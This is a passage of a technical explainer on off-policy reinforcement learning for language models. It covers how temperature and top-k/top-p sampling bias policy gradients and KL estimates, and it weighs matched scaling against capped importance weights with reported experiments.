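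The opposite push, away from the sampler, has no stopping point even when the sampler is fixed, because KL(μ ‖ π) can grow without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) derives the same term for whole replies and shows that subtracting a baseline c from every reward adds −c · KL(μ ‖ π) to the loss, apart from a constant. When training is off-policy, the baseline therefore affects how strongly the learner follows or avoids the sampler.

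Marek and Ryabinin tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They slightly perturbed the sampler's weights and varied only how they converted rewards into advantages. When the sampler was refreshed throughout training, training was least stable with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure and most stable with group-centered rewards, as expected if drift grows with the average advantage. When the sampler never changed, training was stable only with the 1/0 rewards. Because the mismatch came from altered weights, the experiment supports the mechanism but does not measure the size of the effect for a given temperature or top-p.

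Clipping offers little protection in pipeline B. It has no effect at the first update, and at later ones it limits movement away from π_old, not the distance between π_old and μ. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of treating over-length replies, which gave the batch different average advantages per token, and measured the gap that opened between the two in the learner's entropy under truncated sampling. When each batch was split into four clipped updates, the gap was about seven times as large per batch as with a single update, or 1.7 times as large per update. Under exact sampling, 1% of that gap remained.

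### Why centering rewards within a group is not enough

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages of the replies to one prompt sum to zero. In expectation, this sets c to zero and removes the drift only at the first token of the reply, where all replies share the same prefix and the group mean estimates the expected reward from that point.

The replies diverge later. Suppose half of them begin with a plan that succeeds 80% of the time and half with one that succeeds 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.5, so a success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −0.5. The average advantage is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3 after the good plan and −0.3 after the bad one.

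If replies of both kinds later reach a position with the five-token distribution, top-p 0.85 gives a drift of 0.3 × (μ − π) after the good plan and −0.3 × (μ − π) after the bad one. The logit of "odd" falls by 0.021 in the first case and rises by 0.021 in the second, even if the choice of word at that point does not affect the answer. The two changes would cancel if the network treated both prefixes as the same state. In practice, the prefixes lead to different distributions, kept sets and kept masses, so the learner's distribution moves toward the sampler's after promising beginnings and away from it after poor ones.

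Differences in length add to this. The advantages sum to zero across replies, but a loss that weights every token equally gives longer replies more weight. Suppose two successful replies have 500 tokens each and six failures have 1,000 each. The successes have an advantage of +0.75 and the failures −0.25, so the average per token is (1,000 × 0.75 − 6,000 × 0.25) / 7,000, or −0.107. For a group-mean baseline, Wang and colleagues give this average as the covariance of reward and length divided by the mean length. The group can therefore be left with a constant push even after summing over all positions.

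Marek and Ryabinin note that a baseline equal to the expected reward at each prefix would remove the drift in expectation. PPO's value model is trained to estimate this expected reward, so the remaining drift depends on the model's errors. GRPO has no value model. Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering, which subtracts the expected score and leaves the baseline unchanged.

### The two jobs of the old policy

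The failures of pipelines A and B have a common origin in the PPO formula, where π_old serves two purposes at once. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, separated them by moving the denominator outside the minimum:

(1/π_old) · min( π · A, clip(π, (1 − ε) · π_old, (1 + ε) · π_old) · A )

The π_old in the leading fraction corrects for how often each token occurs in the data, so it has to be the behaviour policy, μ. The π_old inside the clip limits how far one batch can move the learner. Any recent version of the learner can do that job, and they call it the proximal policy, π_prox. Giving each its own symbol produces the decoupled objective:

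(π_prox / μ) · min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), with r = π / π_prox

If π_prox is the unadjusted learner at the start of the batch, the outer weights in the T = 0.5 example are still 0.68, 1.36, 2.27, 4.87 and 11.4, but r starts at 1 for every token. All five tokens therefore receive a gradient whether the advantage is positive or negative, and a constant advantage again has no expected effect at the first update. Pipeline A uses μ in both places, which makes the step limit wrong from the start, while Pipeline B uses the recent learner in both places and so omits the correction for the sampler. For truncated samplers, the outer weight equals the kept mass at every sampled token and cannot restore the tokens that the engine excluded.

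Hilton and colleagues tested both single-policy versions on 16 video games from the Procgen benchmark. They delayed using the data for a fixed number of iterations, so that it came from an outdated policy. Using the recent policy in both places, as in pipeline B, made training highly unstable even with slight delays. Using the behaviour policy in both places, as in pipeline A, slowed learning when the delay was short, though its more conservative updates helped with very old data. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data was about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 game steps.

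The experiment used small networks playing games, and the mismatch came from a delay. A delayed policy differs from the current one in ways that change over training, whereas a low temperature favours the most probable tokens in every batch. The experiment therefore shows that the two roles need different policies, but not how much damage a particular temperature would do.

Some recent systems for language models use the engine's probabilities for the behaviour policy. Fakoor and colleagues compute every ratio against the log-probability the engine recorded. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a filter that compares the engine's probabilities with the current learner's. If log(π_old/π), averaged over a reply, exceeds a threshold and the reply has a negative advantage, the system leaves that reply out of the policy loss. Because π_old comes from the engine, the filter responds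 both to learner updates and to differences in how the engine and the learner compute probabilities. It works only if the engine's probabilities describe the distribution that produced the tokens.

### The KL penalty on tokens from an adjusted sampler

Training systems usually estimate the KL penalty from the same sampled tokens, so the sampler affects it too. Let the reference model have these probabilities:

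| Token | Learner π | Reference π_ref | log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.095 |
| cold | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.077 |
| wet | 0.15 | 0.13 | +0.143 |
| odd | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.560 |
| green | 0.03 | 0.01 | +1.099 |

Weighting the log-ratios by the learner's probabilities gives the true divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.027 nats. Most of the positive contributions come from "odd" and "green", which are more likely under the learner than under the reference model. With top-p 0.85, the engine never samples either token, and the average log-ratio becomes −0.050, even though a KL divergence cannot be negative.

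For any truncated sampler with kept set S, the average splits into two parts:

average log-ratio = KL between the two models renormalised over S + log( π(S) / π_ref(S) )

Renormalising both models over the three kept tokens gives a divergence of 0.004. The learner's kept mass is 0.90 and the reference's is 0.95, which adds log(0.90/0.95) = −0.054 and brings the estimate to −0.050. The estimate turns negative when the learner has moved enough probability out of the kept set, a change the penalty is meant to restrain.

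Temperature distorts the estimate as well. The last column below uses GRPO's estimator, x − log x − 1 with x = π_ref/π:

| Tokens drawn from | Average log-ratio | Average of x − log x − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Top-p 0.85 | −0.050 | 0.005 |
| T = 0.5 | −0.064 | 0.008 |
| T = 2 | 0.142 | 0.058 |

GRPO's estimator is never negative, which makes the sampling error harder to notice. Under top-p 0.85, it gives a plausible value that is less than a fifth of the correct one. *MDPO* (2025), a study of language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, uses another non-negative estimator, half the squared log-ratio, because the plain log-ratio could reward "negative divergences". That estimator also averages 0.005 here, so it does not correct the sampling error either.

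The learner and the reference model are usually identical at the start of training. Every log-ratio is then zero under any sampler, so an initial check of the KL value passes, as the check of the PPO ratio does in pipeline B.

### When a negative estimate becomes a reward

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its TRL training library warns users about this problem. The training reward is R = r − β · KL, so a negative KL estimate adds to the reward. If every position in a 100-token reply matched the example with top-p 0.85, and β were 0.15, the reply would receive a bonus of 0.76 instead of the correct penalty of 0.40.

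The FAQ names top-k sampling and minimum lengths as causes of negative KL estimates. With top-k, the learner can flatten its distribution so that the top tokens have lower probabilities than under the reference model, while the engine keeps selecting them. With a minimum length, a negative estimate requires the learner to make the end marker more likely and the other tokens less likely. The FAQ describes the reverse, a model that makes the end marker very unlikely and all other tokens very likely, which would make the log-ratios positive. Suppose the reference model gives the end marker a probability of 0.10 and the learner raises it to 0.50, scaling the other tokens down evenly. While the engine blocks the end marker, every token it draws has a log-ratio of log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, although the true divergence is 0.51.

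How training can exploit the bonus depends on where the system puts the KL term. When the term is part of the reward, the log-ratio is a fixed number for each token. A positive bonus makes that token more likely, which shrinks the bonus at the same prefix. But earlier tokens also receive credit for later rewards, so training can still come to favour those that lead to positions with large bonuses.

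If the system instead puts the plain log-ratio in the loss and differentiates it, the reference model drops out of the gradient because its log-probability does not depend on the learner's weights, leaving −β times the expected score. This is zero on-policy, so the term does not restrain the learner. Under an adjusted sampler, it equals the drift that a constant advantage of −β would produce, which pushes the learner away from the sampler. With top-p 0.85, it raises the logits of "odd" and "green" in proportion to 0.07β and 0.03β. This makes the measured KL even more negative, although the true divergence from the reference grows.

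A biased KL measurement can also weaken the penalty. OpenAI's 2019 code, as Hugging Face describes it, adjusted β automatically, with a target KL of 6 for the style tasks. When the measured KL is at least 20% below the target, the controller lowers β at its maximum rate, about 18% over 10,000 steps. OpenAI sampled without truncation, so its KL measurement was sound. With a truncated sampler, the same controller could keep reducing β while the learner moved away from the reference model.

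The FAQ recommends turning off top-k, top-p and the minimum length during PPO training and reports that training with them off usually causes no problems. The affected metric that a user sees during a run may be "objective/kl", which Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation describes as the mean KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy.

### Noise and bias

A single negative KL estimate does not prove that the sampler is wrong. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that the ordinary estimate, an average of sampled log-ratios, can be negative even when the samples come from the right distribution. In the example, "fine" and "cold" have negative log-ratios and make up 75% of exact draws, so most single-token estimates are negative.

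More data separates the two cases. Under exact sampling, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.26. If draws were independent, the average over 100 draws would have a standard error of 0.026, about as large as the true value of 0.027, and negative averages would be common. Over 10,000 draws, the standard error would fall to 0.0026 and the average would settle near 0.027. Under top-p 0.85, it would settle near −0.050. Tokens within a reply depend on one another, so real batches need more data than this calculation suggests, but an average that stays negative over many large batches indicates bias.

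### Correcting the estimate

For a sampler that can produce every token, an importance weight restores the average. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies GRPO's estimator by the ratio between the current and the old policy:

(π / π_old) · ( x − log x − 1 ), with x = π_ref / π

If π_old is the distribution that produced the tokens, it cancels from the expectation and leaves Σ_a π(a) · (x − log x − 1), which equals KL(π ‖ π_ref). In the T = 0.5 example, the average rises from 0.008 to the correct 0.027.

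The weight also repairs the gradient, which is wrong in the original GRPO formula even with on-policy data. Differentiating x − log x − 1 gives the score multiplied by 1 − π_ref/π. Averaged over the learner's own tokens, this is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. In the weighted version, the derivative of the ratio contributes as well, and the two parts combine to

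(π / π_old) · log(π / π_ref) · ∇ log π

whose average is the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref). The difference is largest for tokens that the learner has nearly abandoned. Suppose a sampled token has a probability of 0.001 under the learner and 0.1 under the reference model. The original formula multiplies its score by −99, and the corrected one, at a ratio of 1, by −4.6. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to these unbounded factors. It also reports that some domains, such as mathematics, do better with a weak KL penalty or none.

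Other papers also show the need for a weight. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the usual estimators give biased gradients on tokens from an older policy, though half the squared log-ratio is generally less biased than the other two. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that all the configurations it examines are biased off-policy, and notes that a token-level weight corrects the gradient of the token-level KL. Correcting for the change in how often whole replies occur requires multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in each reply, and for long replies that product varies so much that the estimate becomes very noisy.

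The same caution applies when the KL term compares the learner with the sampler, as in the method of Fakoor and colleagues. They use GRPO's estimator on tokens from the behaviour policy and point out that it matches KL(π ‖ μ) only to second order, so it is accurate only while the ratios stay close to 1. At T = 0.5 in the example, the estimator averages 0.102, while the true value is 0.193.

DeepSeek's correction requires the denominator to be the probability under the distribution that sampled the tokens. In pipeline B, π_old is the unadjusted learner, so the weight is 1 at the first update and the estimate stays at 0.008. Under top-p 0.85, the correction is inadequate even with the correct denominator. Every kept token has a weight of 0.90, which lowers the estimate from 0.0051 to 0.0046, while the true value is 0.027. The filter removes "odd" and "green", which account for 0.022 of that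 value, and reweighting the other three tokens cannot recover their log-ratios.

One way around the missing tokens is to compute part of the KL directly from the two models' probabilities, which does not require drawing the tokens at all. The full divergence in the example consists of three pieces:

- 0.0207 from the shift of probability between the kept set and the rest
- 0.0032 from changes within the kept set
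- 0.0028 from changes within the rest

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an estimate that keeps the most probable tokens separate and merges all others into a single category. With the top three tokens, it would give 0.0239 here, because it misses only the changes within the merged category. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) removes that gap by computing the contribution of the top tokens exactly, drawing one additional token from the rest, and weighting that token by the total probability of the rest. Both methods need more than the log-probability of the token in the reply.

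Renormalising both models over the kept set, as pipeline C would, gives a KL of 0.004. This is the correct KL divergence between the two truncated distributions, but it reflects almost none of the change in the full model because it ignores the probability that has moved to "odd" and "green". At T = 0.5, dividing both models' logits by the temperature gives 0.018. The reference model needs the same adjustment as the learner. If the training program adjusts only the learner, the KL is 0.105 under top-p 0.85, or 0.141 at T = 0.5, while the two models are still identical.

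## Temperature: scaling the learner to match, or correcting with importance weights

When the engine samples at a temperature T other than 1, a training system can keep its updates consistent in two ways. In the matched setting, which is pipeline C applied to temperature, the training program divides the learner's logits by the same T. In the decoupled setting, it leaves the learner at temperature 1 and multiplies each token's contribution by the importance weight π/μ, where μ is the tempered probability the engine recorded. Either way, a constant advantage no longer produces drift. The two settings improve different policies, and their updates differ in how noisy they are.

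### Matched temperature and the factor 1/T

Let π_T be the learner's distribution after division by the temperature. Its log-probability and score are

log π_T(a) = z_a / T − log Σ_v exp(z_v / T)

∇ log π_T(a) = (1/T) · ( ∇z_a − Σ_v π_T(v) ∇z_v )

The factor 1/T comes from differentiating z/T. At T = 1, drawing "wet" with an advantage of 1 raises its logit by 0.85. At T = 0.5, the same draw raises it by 2 × (1 − 0.066) = 1.87 and lowers the logits of "fine" by 1.47, "cold" by 0.37, "odd" by 0.03 and "green" by 0.01. The changes to each logit still average to zero over tokens drawn from π_T.

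With plain gradient steps, the factor at T = 0.5 acts like a doubled learning rate. Most systems use Adam or a variant of it, which divides each step by a running average of the gradient's size, so a constant factor largely cancels. Temperature still affects PPO's clipping. If training widens the gap between two logits by 0.1, the relative odds of the two tokens change by 11% at T = 1 but by 22% at T = 0.5, so the tempered ratio reaches the clipping limit after a smaller change in the weights.

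Because the tokens and the scores both belong to π_T, the expected update is the gradient of the tempered policy's reward:

E[A · ∇ log π_T] = ∇ Σ_a π_T(a) · A(a), with A held fixed

Matched training therefore maximises the reward of the model as sampled at T. It does not directly optimise the same model at temperature 1.

### OpenAI's 2019 code and the test without scaling

OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code is an early example of the matched setting, but there is little evidence that dividing by the temperature matters there. Hugging Face describes its informal test without the division in one sentence, without giving the temperature, the task or the number of runs. Its version for the ICLR blog track repeats the sentence and adds no figures.

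The faster rise in KL and the loss of performance are consistent with the drift that a mismatched temperature produces, but the test could not isolate that drift as the cause. Leaving out the division by T also removes the factor 1/T from the gradient and changes the log-ratios in the KL estimate, so any of these three effects could have contributed.

The training library verl also uses the same temperature for sampling and for the learner's log-probabilities, so Pan had to modify it to set the two temperatures separately.

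### Using the model at another temperature

A model trained at one temperature may later run at another. The relative odds of two tokens then change according to

odds in use = (odds in training)^(T_train / T_use)

Suppose a learner picks the right one of two tokens 99% of the time at T = 0.5. If users sample at T = 1, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the right token comes up 91% of the time. In a reply with 20 such choices, the chance of getting them all right drops from 82% to 15%. Training a model at T = 1.2 and using it at 0.6 instead squares the odds, which makes the right token more likely where it was already ahead and less likely where it was behind.

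Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) made this second kind of change in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at Nvidia with a sampling temperature of 1.2, then evaluated it at 0.6 with top-p 0.95. They also evaluated the starting model at 0.6, so the comparison between the two is fair at that setting, but it does not measure the effect of changing the temperature. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) uses the same settings for training and evaluation, a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20.

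Tests at several temperatures give no general rule. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) sampled a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 58.25% of the problems at least once at T = 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8. The largest gap is fewer than four problems. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning often did better at higher evaluation temperatures, while a model trained only to reduce its own entropy did steadily worse as the temperature rose.

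### Why importance weights work for temperature

The decoupled setting keeps the temperature-1 policy as the target. Weighting each token by π/μ turns an average over the sampler's draws into an average over the learner's:

Σ_a μ(a) · ( π(a) / μ(a) ) · A(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ_a π(a) · A(a) ∇ log π(a)

The identity requires μ(a) to be positive wherever π(a) is, which holds at any positive temperature but not under truncation. At T = 0.5, "green" occurs about 26 times in 10,000 draws. Each occurrence gets a weight of 11.4, for a total of about 300, the count expected at temperature 1.

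The learner's temperature does not have to be 1. If developers plan to run the finished model at 0.6, they can sample at 1, compute the learner's probabilities at 0.6 and weight by π_0.6/μ. Training improves the policy at the learner's temperature, using replies drawn at the sampler's temperature.

Systems usually apply the weights token by token, which leaves the distribution of prefixes uncorrected, and the effect can be large. In Pan's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the learner's entropy over the first five training steps averaged 0.74 to 0.96 nats when the engine sampled at temperature 1, but 0.28 to 0.30 when it sampled at 0.8. Both sets of runs started from the same model, and the learner's temperature was 1 throughout. The entropy was lower because sampling at 0.8 produced prefixes after which the learner already put most of its probability on a few tokens. The weights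 also don't correct the advantages, which depend on the mean reward of the group of responses the sampler produced.

### The noise in exact weights and the cost of capping them

Exact weights are right on average but can be noisy. One measure of the noise is the average squared weight, the inverse of the effective sample size:

E_μ[(π/μ)²] = Σ_a π(a)^(2 − 1/T) · Σ_a π(a)^(1/T)

*Let it Calm* (Yang, Yang et al., 2025) proves that this quantity is smallest at T = 1 and grows as the temperature moves away from 1 in either direction. In the five-token example, it is 1.70 at T = 0.5, 1.03 at T = 0.8 and 1.14 at T = 2.

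At low temperatures, the average squared weight is much larger with a real vocabulary. At T = 0.5 the exponent in the first sum is zero, so every token contributes 1, however rare it is. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and a second sum of 0.34, as in the example, the average squared weight would be about 17,000. Nearly all of that comes from tokens so rare that most batches contain none of them, but when one does occur, its weight can dominate the update.

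Training systems therefore cap the weight, often at 2. The literature calls this truncated importance sampling, although it has nothing to do with top-k or top-p. The cap limits the noise but brings back some of the drift. The last three columns below show its effect at T = 0.5, with drift measured for a constant advantage of 1:

| Token | Exact weight, T = 0.8 | Exact weight, T = 0.5 | Capped at 2 | Drift without weights | Drift with capped weights |
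|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.68 | +0.234 | +0.042 |
| cold | 1.05 | 1.36 | 1.36 | −0.067 | +0.021 |
| wet | 1.19 | 2.27 | 2 | −0.084 | −0.005 |
| odd | 1.44 | 4.87 | 2 | −0.056 | −0.035 |
| green | 1.78 | 11.4 | 2 | −0.027 | −0.022 |

Capped weights remove more than 80% of the drift on "fine" but less than 20% of the drift on "green". A learner trained with them still loses rare tokens unnecessarily.

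At T = 0.8 the cap does not affect any of the five tokens. With the same normalising constant, it would affect only tokens with a probability below about 1.9%. A mild change of temperature therefore leaves most importance weights exact, at least until the learner's parameters move away from the sampler's.

### Cooling an outdated sampler

Pan tested the decoupled setting with a sampler that was also out of date. Large training systems often let the engine run on older weights because generation is slow. Pan imitated this by copying the learner's weights to the engine only once every 192 updates, so the importance weights had to correct for the engine's outdated weights as well as for temperature.

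The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the task was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Each run lasted 300 steps. Each update used 16 prompts with eight replies each and took one optimizer step, with the importance weights capped at 2. Every ten steps, Pan measured greedy accuracy on 1,319 test problems using the learner's current parameters.

With sampling at temperature 1, all three runs reached about 0.80 accuracy and then broke down between steps 180 and 190. At step 190 their accuracy was 0.53, 0.32 and 0.32. The refresh at step 192 copied the learner's degraded weights into the engine, and the runs finished at 0.61, 0.59 and 0.47. With sampling at 0.8, none of the three decoupled runs broke down, and they finished at 0.848, 0.857 and 0.859. A single run at 0.9 dipped to 0.70 at step 190 and recovered.

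The KL divergence between learner and sampler grew faster at temperature 1, passing one nat per token between steps 171 and 181, whereas at 0.8 it never exceeded 0.20. A temperature of 0.8 creates a mismatch before training has changed anything, but this initial KL is only about 0.014 nats in the five-token example. Pan attributes the slower growth at 0.8 to the cooler sampler drawing tokens that already have high probability under the learner, since the learner's probabilities for those tokens change more slowly than for rare ones.

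Pan also asked whether a smaller learning rate would have the same effect as cooling, and compared cooling with μ-GRPO, an update rule that limits the ratio between learner and sampler probabilities and discards some bad replies. The table gives the average accuracy over the last five measurements for two data seeds. The learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Sampling T | Updates between refreshes | Runs that broke down | Accuracy |
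|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | 1.0 | 96 | 0 of 2 | 0.857 |
| Capped weights | 0.8 | 96 | 0 of 2 | 0.861 |
| Capped weights | 1.0 | 192 | 2 of 2 | 0.605 |
| Capped weights | 0.8 | 192 | 0 of 2 | 0.857 |
| Capped weights, rate 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 | 192 | 0 of 2 | 0.824 |
| Capped weights, rate 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 | 192 | 0 of 2 | 0.789 |
| μ-GRPO | 1.0 | 192 | 0 of 2 | 0.837 |
| μ-GRPO | 0.8 | 192 | 0 of 2 | 0.824 |

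Lower learning rates prevented the breakdown, but the model learned less in the same number of updates. Cooling allowed the refresh interval to double without a loss of accuracy. At the shorter interval, cooling made almost no difference because there was little mismatch to prevent.

With a refresh every 192 updates, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version of the model broke down at step 120 at temperature 1 and at step 180 at temperature 0.8. Pan predicted from these two runs that an interval of 144 would be too long at temperature 1 but short enough at temperature 0.8. On two data seeds, the runs at temperature 1 broke down before their first refresh and finished at 0.68 and 0.81, while those at temperature 0.8 reached it intact and finished at 0.92 and 0.93.

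The prediction covered only the first refresh, and the results were less clear in the second cycle. One cooled run became unstable from step 230 and recovered when the engine received new weights at step 288. An earlier attempt at the other cooled run, which stopped at step 287, also dropped at step 280. On one of the two seeds, the cooled and uncooled runs averaged almost the same over the last five measurements (0.816 and 0.818).

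### The matched control and the limits of cooling

Pan also tested whether separating the temperatures mattered by running the matched setting, with the 1.5-billion-parameter learner scored at 0.8 too. Both runs, one per refresh interval, were stable, with a final accuracy of 0.864 at 96 updates between refreshes and 0.843 at 192. The cooler data seem to account for the stability, regardless of the scoring temperature. One matched run per interval is too few to rank the two settings, and greedy decoding picks the same token at every temperature, so the accuracy figures do not show how either learner would perform when sampled at temperature 1.

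Lowering the temperature further did not help. After 110 steps, the KL between learner and sampler was 0.055 nats at T = 0.8, 0.060 at 0.7 and 0.083 at 0.6. With 288 updates between refreshes, every temperature failed within the 300 steps. Accuracy began to fall at step 190 at T = 1, step 250 at 0.8, steps 190 to 200 at 0.7 and step 300 at 0.6. On MATH, a harder problem set, Pan doubled the learning rate to provoke a breakdown. Sampling at 0.8 delayed the breakdown or made it milder but did not prevent it, and the one run at 0.6 failed earlier than the runs at T = 1.

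Runs that sampled at temperature 0.8 without importance weights collapsed even at the 96-update interval. Three runs reached between 0.81 and 0.85, then fell to 0.03, 0.35 and 0.29. This setup is pipeline B with an outdated sampler. The temperature mismatch cannot explain the whole decline, because an uncorrected run at temperature 1 also fell, from 0.82 to 0.72, although its engine received new model parameters every 64 updates. The experiment does show that sampling at 0.8 was no substitute for importance weights.

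All of Pan's runs used one model family and mathematics problems. They also refreshed the sampler's weights at a fixed interval, whereas in a production system the age of those weights varies from reply to reply. The value of 0.8 is therefore best read as a setting that worked in these runs.

### Why low temperatures can also destabilise training

Liu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Early in training, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 made their runs unstable, and reward and accuracy on AIME problems fell sharply. Runs at 1.2 began with lower rewards but improved steadily and overtook the lower-temperature runs. The higher temperature also did better late in training, when the model was already strong. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.6 to a lack of variety in the replies, which led the model to over-exploit poor patterns.

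GRPO depends on variety among the replies to each prompt. If all the replies in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. Sampling at a lower temperature produces more groups like this.

Pan describes the Nvidia result as on-policy and reconciles the two findings by arguing that a low sampling temperature always reduces variety, while a high one makes the mismatch grow faster once the sampler's weights are old. A higher temperature can therefore be better when the weights are fresh, because only the loss of variety matters then, but the growing mismatch can outweigh that benefit as the weights age. This is plausible, but no experiment here varies temperature and the age of the weights together across the whole range from 0.6 to 1.2, and Liu and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the model.

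The scoring may differ too. If Liu and colleagues kept verl's single temperature setting, their learner used the sampling temperature, and the factor 1/T was twice as large at 0.6 as at 1.2. Their variant of Adam would absorb most of this difference, but they took four updates per batch, so clipping would have started after smaller changes at 0.6. Pan took one update per batch and kept the learner at temperature 1, so neither effect applies.

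### Temperatures that change within a reply

A single temperature applies the same amount of randomness to every token. Yang and colleagues argue that variety is worth more at the start of a reply, where the model chooses its approach, than later, when it fills in details. Their method, exploratory annealed decoding, lowers the temperature as the reply grows:

T_t = max( 1 + T_max − e^(t/d), T_min )

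Here t is the position in the reply and d sets how fast the temperature falls. The starting temperature T_max is 1.2, and T_min is 0.1 for the smaller models and 0.8 for the largest. d starts at 25 and grows by 5 with each training step, because replies get longer during training. At step 100 it is 525, so for the smaller models the formula starts at 1.2, falls to 1 at about the 96th token and reaches 0.1 at about the 390th. In practice, the engine stays at temperature 1 for the first few tokens, which often belong to a fixed template.

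At T = 0.1 a weight can become enormous. The engine draws "cold" about once in 1,000 times instead of once in four, so its exact weight is 256. Yang and colleagues cap the weight and keep the ordinary PPO ratio beside it:

min( π_old / μ, cap ) · ( π / π_old ) · A

This has the structure of Hilton and colleagues' decoupled objective, with μ as the annealed distribution and a cap on the outer weight.

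Yang and colleagues compared annealing with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on mathematics problems. They sampled 16 replies per problem and measured whether the best one was correct and whether even the worst one was. Annealing without the correction beat the fixed temperatures on the best-reply measure for both small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On the worst-reply measure, the gains faded over time unless they added the correction. An uncorrected run on the Qwen model also became unstable. An uncorrected schedule can therefore score well on the best of 16 replies while the model becomes less reliable.

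A matched version of annealing would divide the learner's logits at each position by the temperature used there. It would need no importance weights at the first update, but the factor 1/T in the gradient would vary within the reply, from 0.83 at a temperature of 1.2 to 10 at 0.1. Adam cannot cancel a factor that differs between tokens of the same batch. At T = 0.1, "fine" has a tempered probability of 0.999, so most draws of it would barely change its logit, but a rare draw of "cold" would produce a gradient on that token's logit of almost 10 times the advantage.

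Other methods learn the temperature during training. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) uses the fact that every finished reply has a temperature at which it would have been most likely. This temperature is low for a reply made of common tokens and high for one with several rare tokens. The method shifts sampling toward temperatures that favour replies with positive advantages, without extra generation. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a temperature policy alongside the language model on the same reward, so the temperature can vary by prompt and by position.

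A training program with one global temperature cannot score such replies correctly. In the matched setting, the engine has to return each token's temperature along with the token. In the decoupled setting, the processed log-probability is enough.

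## Top-k and top-p: why importance weights fail and what works instead

Importance weights can correct for temperature because every token can still be sampled. If top-p 0.85 excludes the token "green", the engine never samples it, so there are no samples of it to reweight. Avoiding drift requires either sampling without truncation or changing how the learner computes its probabilities.

### The support condition

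The support of a distribution is the set of tokens that have a positive probability under it. Let f(a) be any quantity that belongs to a token, such as its advantage times its score. Importance weights recover the learner's average of f only if μ(a) is positive wherever π(a) is positive and f(a) is not zero. This is the support condition. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a sampler violates the condition at every prefix where it removes a token. The weighted average then covers only the kept set S:

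Σ_{a in S} μ(a) · ( π(a) / μ(a) ) · f(a) = Σ_{a in S} π(a) · f(a)

A larger batch does not help, because the missing terms can never appear in it.

Statistics computed from the sampled ratios have the same gap. Total variation, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that it equals half the average of |π/μ − 1| over the sampler's tokens if the support condition holds. With top-p 0.85, every ratio is 0.90 and the formula gives 0.05. The true distance is 0.10, and the missing 0.05 comes from "odd" and "green".

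### The same weight for every kept token

Under truncation, the exact weight π/μ equals the kept mass π(S) for every token the engine can draw. In the example, it is 0.90 for "fine", "cold" and "wet". Multiplying the update from every possible draw at a prefix by 0.90 has the same effect as lowering the learning rate by 10% at that prefix. It shrinks both the drift and the part of the update that carries information about the rewards by a tenth, so their ratio stays the same.

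The table shows the expected changes to the logits when every token has an advantage of 1. The third column shows the contributions "odd" and "green" would have made if the engine had sampled them 7% and 3% of the time.

| Token | No weight | Exact weight (0.90) | Missing draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | +0.056 | +0.050 | −0.050 |
| cold | +0.028 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| wet | +0.017 | +0.015 | −0.015 |
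| odd | −0.070 | −0.063 | +0.063 |
| green | −0.030 | −0.027 | +0.027 |

The second and third columns cancel exactly. Exact weights scale the sampled tokens correctly, and all the remaining error comes from the absent tokens.

With exact weights, the system maximises Σ_{a in S} π(a) · A(a), which is the learner's expected advantage if every excluded token had an advantage of zero. The update therefore treats the excluded tokens as worse than average after a promising beginning and better than average after a poor one, although the batch contains no evidence for either.

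Another choice of weights would not help. Each draw of a kept token lowers the logit of "green" by 0.03 times the weight, so the expected change is −0.03 times the average weight, which is zero only if the average weight is zero. The expected change to the logit of a kept token a is then μ(a) times its weight, which is zero only if that weight is zero. Wang and colleagues use this argument to prove that the only weighting that removes the drift is the one that discards every sampled token.

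With vLLM's default raw log-probabilities the weight is 1, and the update is the uncorrected one in the first column.

### Weights for whole replies

Some algorithms multiply the token ratios together and apply the product to the entire reply. Under truncation, each ratio is the kept mass at that token, so the product can favor one reply over another that earned the same reward.

Wang and colleagues construct an example with two-token replies, all with an advantage of 1. The engine samples the first token without truncation from two openings with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The engine then picks the most probable second token, which has probability 0.51 after the first opening and 0.99 after the second. The importance weight of the whole reply is therefore also 0.51 or 0.99. The update raises the logit of the second opening by 0.077 and lowers that of the first by the same amount, although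 both openings have the same advantage.

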